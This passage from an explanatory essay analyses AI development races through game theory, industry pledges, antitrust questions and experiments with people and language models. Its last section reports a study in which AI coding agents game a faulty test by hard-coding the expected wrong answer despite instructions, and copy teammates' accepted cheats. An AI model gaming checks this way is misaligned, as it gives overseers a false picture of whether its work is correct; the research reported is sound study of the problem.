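Signers that never punish are free-riders. As in the earlier model of peer sanctions, they can replace punishers by chance, and false pledgers can then exploit them. But the industry can become safe again if the risk is above 0.34. Two false pledgers who race each other earn the same as two open risk-takers, so open risk-takers can replace false pledgers by chance, and honest signers can then spread again.

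Han and colleagues also model punishment by an institution. The institution slows any signer that cheats, even when both firms in a race cheat, so a firm does better by openly refusing to sign than by signing and cheating. The results resemble those for peer punishment, but a weaker penalty reduces unsafe conduct less. If the institution slows a cheat by only half a step, the cheat still moves as fast as the firm it cheated.

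### What the pledge needs in order to work

Penalties are the first requirement. Signing must also be cheap. Han and colleagues define a cost of signing but never vary it, although it can undo the result. A signer pays the cost whether or not its partner signs, so a cost of *k* per round raises the threshold to

*p* > 1 − (51 − 2*k*)/77

At a cost of 5 a round, about a tenth of what a safe firm earns, the threshold rises from 0.34 to 0.47. At a cost of about 17, the threshold is back at 0.78 and the pledge has no benefit.

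Others must also discover breaches while the race is still on, and cheating is hardest to deter where the technology is only moderately dangerous. Suppose a cheat who is discovered always loses its income as well as the prize. Keeping the promise brings 51 a round. At a risk of 0.6, undetected cheating against an honest signer brings 61, so a 16 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating the worse choice. At a risk of 0.4, it brings 91, and the chance of discovery has to be 44 per cent.

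The model has two firms, and either can cancel the agreement by refusing to sign. Han and colleagues leave larger agreements to later work. If the same rule applied to five firms, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of signing, the agreement would take effect 59 per cent of the time.

Letting firms refuse to pledge is also less attractive once harm to outsiders is counted. If a disaster harms other people as much as it harms the firm, an all-safe industry is better overall when the risk of disaster is above 0.17. Between 0.17 and 0.34, firms that openly take risks would still prevail, which benefits the firms but leaves everyone else worse off.

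### Pledging the prize

A developer can also adopt a windfall clause, committing in advance to donate a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues found that this works like reducing enmity, because losing the race matters less when the winner keeps a smaller share of the profits.

Let τ be the share of the prize that firms pledge and *w* how bad they consider the donation, from 0 (as good as winning it themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The enmity between the firms, *e*, then falls to

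*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*)

Take the case in which a firm leads by 0.2, everyone knows it, and enmity is 0.8. With *w* at 0.3, the formulas of Bova and colleagues give:

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **50%** | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| **81%** | 1 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| **100%** | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

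The leader triples its expected payoff by promising to give away four fifths of the prize, because it would otherwise have a 75 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. It does best with the smallest clause that makes the race fully safe. In this example, some clause would benefit the leader as long as *w* is below 0.8.

Bova and colleagues also find that firms have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors. They suggest that the clause should bind only if every competitor signs, so that no firm risks giving up profits while its rivals keep theirs. A leader that learns how far ahead it is would often like to weaken a strict clause but usually still prefer it to no clause.

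That comparison concerns firms that have not yet won. Once the race is over, the winner gains nothing more from safety, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. This is the last-round problem of repeated games, and it arises when the clause is worth the most money. The clause does not reduce the reward for speed if firms expect the winner to ignore it.

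One of Gan's calculations indicates what a partial windfall clause might achieve, although he does not model one. If three racing labs gave away two thirds of the commercial prize to causes they did not value, the prize's share of the industry's total value would fall from 50 to 25 per cent. His labs then cut capability research from 50 to 8 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. A common rule on speed brings that chance down to 6 per cent.

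### A pledge without penalties: the chemical industry

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies faced public distrust and the prospect of stricter laws. The American industry's trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

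In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They followed members and non-members before and after it began, using the emissions that American plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly.

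Companies that choose to join may differ from others in ways that also affect their emissions, which weakens the comparison. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger corrected statistically for the decision to join in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Emissions across the whole sample were falling by about 4 per cent a year.

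In the commitment model, false pledgers gain the reputation that comes with a promise without keeping it. Evidence from Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme, is mixed. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry* (2013) found that member plants polluted more than comparable non-members, but *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two thirds.

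The most likely explanation is who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, so a company has reason to adopt good practice when its competitors share it. Toxic emissions mostly affect the neighbours. A pledge without penalties may therefore help firms do what is already in their interest but do little about harm to others. The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

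### A pledge with backing: the nuclear operators

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees describes its work in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close them all, which is the strongest form of the shared blame discussed in the section on reputation.

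Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and rate each plant. The institute keeps its reports confidential, but at a yearly meeting it showed chief executives how their plants compared with the others. The utilities' mutual insurer required membership and considered the ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can shut a plant down, served as a backstop to the institute and the insurer.

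At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure moved the company only after the regulator had shown the consequences of ignoring it. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote to the board to condemn the management, and the company's two top executives left.

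Emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The whole drop cannot be attributed to the institute, because the commission tightened its own rules in the same years and there was no comparable group of plants outside the scheme.

Nuclear operators also had less to gain by cheating than competitors in a race do. Most were regional monopolies that sold electricity to captive customers at regulated prices, so a utility that cut corners took no business from the others. They also lost little by sharing inspectors and operating experience. The institute is good evidence that backing makes a pledge work, but it never had to restrain a firm that could win a market by breaking its pledge.

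### What AI companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set their own thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

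By the evaluator METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework during 2025. Elon Musk's xAI met the February deadline with a draft, missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August. Publication is the easiest part to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined conduct more broadly, scoring sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises, made in 2023, using what they had disclosed. The average score was just over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven of the companies scored zero. These scores are probably too low, because companies may do more than they disclose, especially on security, though undisclosed efforts can't reassure rivals.

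Some companies have also written exceptions into their pledges. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception for when a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small.

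These clauses resemble trigger strategies. A conditional promise makes sense in a stag hunt, where acting safely is the best choice only if the others do too. But the company that benefits from leaving the pledge also decides whether the condition for leaving has been met, and it may misjudge a rival's progress.

The chance that some company uses its exit also grows with the number of companies. If each of four rivals has an independent 10 per cent chance of using its exit in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 34 per cent. A company that uses its exit then gives the rest a reason to use theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back on its own whenever safeguards were not ready. TIME reported that the new policy promises a delay only if the company believes it leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

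California's SB 53 comes close to the commitment model because it penalises developers for departing from their own frameworks. But using an exit written into the framework does not count as a departure. The law's fines are also too small to threaten the prize, as the penalty in the model does.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of Microsoft, AMD and other firms attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

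The accord describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the signatories set no penalties or means of enforcement, and did not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, reports that the accord runs to 308 words, uses "should" throughout and contains no deadlines. The commentary adds that every leading lab already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the accord required almost no change from its signatories,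 and their rivals could learn almost nothing from their signing about who would keep a more demanding promise.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also suggested that about ten people would form a committee to oversee the industry (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than firms marking only their own (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*). The nuclear institute worked in much the same way, but it was backed by an insurer and a regulator.

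The signatories promised nothing about speed. In Gan's model, the accord can therefore reduce risk only by improving safety work, and faster racing cancels part of the gain. He also notes that the companies do not have to publish the audit results, so customers, rivals and the press may never learn of a breach. One lab's promise to slow down would not do much better unless its rivals were bound too.

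Companies sometimes hold back without a pledge. The day before the signing, OpenAI said it was delaying the release of its Astra 6.1 model because internal tests found it did not meet safety standards. Delaying a nearly finished product like this one costs a lab sales but does not stop its research.

### Pledges as a first step towards law

The best argument for weak pledges is that they can prepare for binding rules. The accord's signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations over time. Voluntary practices have become law before, on a small scale. Leading labs began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and California now requires large developers to have them. By the time California passed its law, legislators could see what a framework looked like and that companies could produce one.

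Han and colleagues argue that a pledge stage before the race also lets safe firms identify competitors that do not intend to be safe, by seeing who refuses to sign. Regulators could use the same information to decide whom to inspect first. This works only if the promise is demanding enough that a careless firm would rather not sign it, and the accord is not that demanding.

The commentator at AI Central warns that if legislators adopt the four layers as they stand, the six signatories will have written rules they already follow, while smaller developers will have to pay to build the same systems from scratch. Whether that harms safety depends on the race. In most of the models described earlier, having fewer competitors reduces the pressure to cut corners, although it also raises prices and leaves customers with less choice.

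Gan notes that codifying the accord would bind every company to its four layers but still leave each one free to choose its speed. A pledge can also delay stricter rules if legislators take it as a sign that the problem is under control. The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care partly to avoid regulation, and its members' pollution record gives little reason to accept such a pledge as a substitute for it.

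### The antitrust question

Pledges to develop more slowly raise an antitrust problem that pledges about audits mostly avoid, because competitors who agree to slow down are restricting competition, whatever their motive. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in its briefing *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat such an agreement as one to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

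On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and wrote that some of the necessary conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver. On 18 September four consumers filed the first lawsuit, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating.

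The plaintiffs want treble damages, which is an expected sanction on restraint itself. Suppose that each round in which the two firms in the original table play safe together costs each of them an expected *y* in lawsuits. Mutual safety then brings 3 − *y* instead of 3, and the threat of retaliation sustains it only if the discount factor δ satisfies

δ ≥ (2 + *y*)/4

In the model, antitrust liability lowers the payoff from safe play, much as a fine lowers the payoff from unsafe play. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625 when the expected cost, *y*, is 0.5, and to 0.75 when *y* is 1. The firm that saw a 30 per cent chance of the race ending within a year, with a discount factor of about 0.67, would keep to the agreement only if *y* stayed below about 0.66.

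The suspicion behind the law is reasonable, because a pacing agreement has the same mathematical structure as a cartel. In both, firms earn more by restraining themselves together, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. A court therefore could not tell from the firms' profits whether the agreement protects the public or exploits it. It would have to ask whether the restraint goes further than safety requires, and whether the companies also coordinate on prices. Gan similarly distinguishes standards for the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but adds that his model does not prove an exemption harmless.

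AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. By contrast, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes legislation and regulatory guidance that would let labs coordinate on safety.

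Guidance would help even without an exemption. The American agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on new guidelines in early 2026, but had not replaced the old ones when AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* appeared. This uncertainty is likely to deter cautious firms most.

The legal risk is therefore greatest for the pledges that would do most to curb the race. Six companies could promise audits at the White House with little legal risk, because audits leave each of them free to compete on speed. A speed limit set by the state would avoid much of the problem, since the firms would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

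## Experiments with people and language models

Retaliation and pledges deter cheating only if someone is willing to punish the cheats, and punishing usually costs something. A purely selfish firm would not pay to punish a rival it will never face again, so threats should be weakest near the end of a race. Economists have run experiments with real money to test whether people behave this way.

### Paying to punish others

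In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000), people played in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round every member received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to all four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group gained 0.6. Each member ended the round with 32 tokens if everyone gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything. The game has the incentives of a four-player prisoner's dilemma.

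The same groups also played ten rounds in which members saw who had given what and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Cutting someone's earnings for the round by 10 per cent cost 1 token, and cutting them to zero cost 30. Everyone knew which round was the last, so by the backward reasoning that Nash described, selfish players would never punish and the option to punish would change nothing.

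In Fehr and Gächter's public goods experiments, between 53 and 75 per cent of participants gave nothing in the final round when they could not punish each other. When they could, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the tokens, and in groups that kept the same members 82.5 per cent of participants gave everything in the final round. The threat of punishment therefore still worked in the last round, where the theory of repeated games predicts that it fails. People punished even when the groups were reshuffled every round and they could expect nothing in return, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger at free riders. A company may be less willing to punish, since its managers spend shareholders' money and cannot easily justify a loss that brings no return.

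Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, took a similar game, adapted from a second Fehr and Gächter experiment of 2002, to 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each token spent on punishment now took three from the target. The results varied enormously, as these average contributions out of 20 tokens show:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
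| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Istanbul** | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Riyadh** | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. The reason is that some participants punished people who had given as much as they had, or more, and in a few cities they did so as harshly as they punished free riders. This was partly revenge. People who had lost tokens to punishment in one round spent more on punishing generous members in the next, although they didn't know who had punished them. Groups cooperated less in cities where people punished generous members more (a rank correlation of −0.90).

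Punishment of cooperators was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that sanctions between individuals work better where the courts and police work well, so they would complement state enforcement and not replace it. The pattern is a correlation across 16 groups of students, so it can't establish the cause. Unlike the students, firms in a race can gain by punishing careful rivals, because slowing a competitor helps them win. The same problem arose in the model of peer sanctions described earlier, when a sanction that did the punisher little harm let it overtake its target.

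*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on the group's earnings, after the cost of punishing, ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss. The best predictor of whether punishment raised or lowered earnings was whether members could talk to each other.

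For technology races, the result on contributions may matter more than the result on earnings, because the earnings go to the players, who represent the firms. If outsiders bear much of the harm from unsafe conduct, punishment that makes firms safer can be worthwhile even when it reduces the firms' earnings.

### People in a technology race

Unlike the games above, the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* can be won. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in the race from the earlier nine-round example, where an unsafe move covers 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earns more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The prize of 100 units was worth £2.

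Only players who won or tied risked losing everything. Their chance of doing so was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Both players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

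Before collecting any data, the researchers registered two main predictions. People would play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and their taste for risk, which a separate gambling task measured, would influence how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither. The last column of the table follows from the rules of the game:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe share of moves | Chance that a winner who plays this way loses everything |
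|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 64% | 6% |
| **60%** | 56% | 33% |
| **90%** | 56% | 51% |

People in the 10 per cent group played unsafe more often, but Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results. Of its members, 69 per cent were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups. The differences between the three groups were no longer significant once the regressions controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

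For players, the experiment's "setback" amounts to a penalty that takes everything a winner has earned, and the maximum risk sets how likely that penalty is. Two players who are always unsafe expect 27 units each when the maximum is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90, compared with 59 each if both are always safe. Yet raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent had no detectable effect on players' behaviour. This is only weak evidence that firms may not respond smoothly to expected sanctions, because the stakes were a few pounds and people may respond differently to a punishment than to bad luck.

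### What predicted unsafe play

With their planned tests unsuccessful, the researchers looked for other patterns. They estimated how several factors change the odds of an unsafe move, meaning the probability of an unsafe move divided by the probability of a safe one. A positive coefficient raises the odds and a negative one lowers them. Their fullest regression gives:

| Factor | Coefficient | Change in odds | p-value |
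|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival played unsafe in the last round** | 0.607 | +83% | 0.002 |
| **Player is one step further ahead** | −0.296 | −26% | 0.048 |
| **Player opened with an unsafe move** | 0.217 | +24% | between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| **Maximum risk of 60% instead of 10%** | −0.132 | −12% | not significant |
| **Maximum risk of 90% instead of 10%** | −0.191 | −17% | not significant |

The p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if none existed. The first coefficient applies to a player who played safe in the last round and is roughly level with the rival. If such a player has a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe after the rival plays safe, the chance is 65 per cent after the rival plays unsafe.

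These results are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose what to test after seeing the data. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, testing ten relationships that do not exist gives a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" result. The response to the rival remains significant after a correction for ten tests, but the effect of position does not. Many people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also copy their partner's last move, which makes the response to the rival more believable.

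Even so, the size of the rival's effect is uncertain. The preregistered regression lets each pair have its own general level of unsafe play, and the rival's coefficient then falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some pairs were less safe than others throughout, perhaps because both players were bold or because an early exchange influenced later play. *Humans Are More Diverse* later reran the main regression on the public data and got almost identical coefficients, which confirms the calculation but adds no new evidence.

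The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, has weaker support. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players were safe in the last round. Adding the regression's other terms gives the effect of an extra step of lead in each situation:

| Last round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| **Both safe** | −26% |
| **Player safe, rival unsafe** | −7% |
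| **Player unsafe, rival safe** | +19% |
| **Both unsafe** | +23% |

Leaders became more cautious after safe moves, but those who had just played unsafe tended to do so again. In a simpler regression that ignores the last round's combination of moves, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play, but the association is not statistically significant. The rules also give a trailing player a reason other than fear to gamble, because a player who ends up behind can never suffer the setback.

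### A model with four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han used the imitation model to explain these patterns, with the same four strategies as before: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start unsafe and then copy the rival's last move.

Always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a player who opens with one unsafe move and then copies the safe rival stays half a step ahead. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that opening is worth about 97 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. Against a rival who copies, the same opening sets off alternating unsafe moves. By the time the opener wins or ties, they have played unsafe in half the rounds or slightly more, and they expect only about 46 units. At a maximum of 60 per cent they expect about 62, so opening with an unsafe move is still worthwhile.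 Retaliation deters in this race because it draws the opener into further risky moves. It also wipes out the opener's lead in every second round, so the two players often finish level and share the prize.

When players reliably copy whatever earns more, the model predicts unsafe play in 99, 98 and 2 per cent of moves at the three levels of risk. People played unsafely in 64, 56 and 56 per cent. To come close to these figures, the researchers had to make the copying very noisy, so that a player adopts a strategy earning 10 units more with a probability of only 52 per cent and 5 per cent of choices are random. The adjusted model reproduces the larger gap between the lowest risk and the other two, but this agreement doesn't test the model, because the researchers built it after seeing how people played and tuned it to the results.

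No race experiment appears to have varied fines, monitoring or reputation directly. Fernández Domingos and Han leave monitoring, liability and commitment to future work, and *Humans Are More Diverse* leaves regulation out of its game. The punishment games and Cason and Gangadharan's enforcement experiment include sanctions but no race. The existing race design could fill this gap with little change. For each unsafe move, one group could pay a fine of 1.4 units, which cancels the extra income from the move, and another could lose half a step, which cancels the lead it gives. If the models of short races are right, the fine would have little effect on behaviour and the lost half step would have a large one.

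### Language models in the same race

Researchers sometimes use language models as cheap stand-ins for people. For *Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, a team including Han had several models play the race against copies of themselves. The table shows the percentage of unsafe moves, with ten races behind each figure for a language model:

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
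| **Prediction of the imitation model** | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| **People, from the second round on** | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84 | 71 | 63 |

None of these models made the predicted jump from nearly all unsafe to nearly all safe play. Claude Opus 5, which the team tested separately, came closer, playing unsafe in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B departed furthest from the prediction, never playing unsafe at any level of risk when the instructions described a technology race. These departures do not refute the imitation model, because it describes a population of strategies competing over a long time, not a language model answering a prompt.

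The wording of the task affected play as much as the rules did. The team presented the same game to Qwen through eight different stories, and the share of unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third. They also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different play from a neutral description when P stood for safe, but none did when Q stood for safe. A single sentence describing the company's executive as cautious or bold had a larger effect. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. In people, measured risk preference had almost no relation to unsafe play.

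Qwen may not have understood the game well enough for its choices to count as strategy. It correctly answered 97 per cent of test questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of those that required calculating expected payoffs. Telling it the result of a calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52 to 76 per cent.

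People and models also differed in how much their play varied. The team sorted the first five rounds of 760 human and AI players into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while GPT-5-nano kept to three in 95 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 to two. Averages can hide such differences. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe in 54 per cent of those rounds and people in 56 per cent, but about half of the model's sequences fitted none of the patterns.

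The factors that predicted the next move also differed. In a statistical model with five factors, the rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano.

Unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of players grew, although theory predicts that more competitors make a race less safe. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of moves respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 per cent. This is a poor test of the prediction because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. Like the earlier experiment in which language models played regulators and users, the study is better evidence about particular models than about firms.

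### Cheating among AI agents

In the race, each model met at most four rivals. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied teams and networks of up to 256 AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests used to check the answer was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated by writing, for example, a program that simply returned the wrong answer the test expected. Team members could read a shared record of one another's earlier programs, with a label of "accepted" or "rejected". The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with these results:

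| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| **Nothing, working alone** | 7% |
| **Teammates' honest work only** | 4% |
| **A teammate's accepted cheat** | 94% |
| **An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed this and penalised the teammate** | 68% |
| **A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected** | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so only large differences between them are informative. In the experiment that tested the audit note, 96 per cent of agents cheated without the note and 68 per cent with it. Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat both because it signals permission and because it shows them a program that passes where every honest one fails. A rejected cheat gives no permission but still shows how to cheat, which would explain why rejection gave so little protection.

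The audit note is the closest thing in these experiments to a sanction, and it cut cheating by less than a third. It combined a reversal with a penalty, so we can't tell which of them mattered. More importantly, the penalty fell on somebody else, and the agents had no indication that they would be penalised too.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When one honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record did not label the teammate's cheat, but 82 per cent did if the record had already marked it as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled records, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

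Vaid planted one agent that always cheated among 256 agents, in networks where each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12 per cent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents who had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70 per cent against 32), but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

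The results again varied by model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat.

Like these agents, firms learn from one another what the authorities let pass. But firms in the imitation model copy conduct that earns more, while many of Vaid's agents copied conduct that had visibly failed. The agents had no money at stake and nothing to lose by being caught. The American paper mills are a better guide to how penalties affect companies, because they did have money at stake, and fines made them more careful.

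Vaid's results apply more directly inside a company that relies on many agents. If an automatic check accepts one agent's shortcut, others that read the same code may repeat it within hours. The company's safety work can then deteriorate without any manager deciding to cut corners, so a fine would have no such decision to deter. It could still give managers a reason to check their agents' work more carefully before accepting it.
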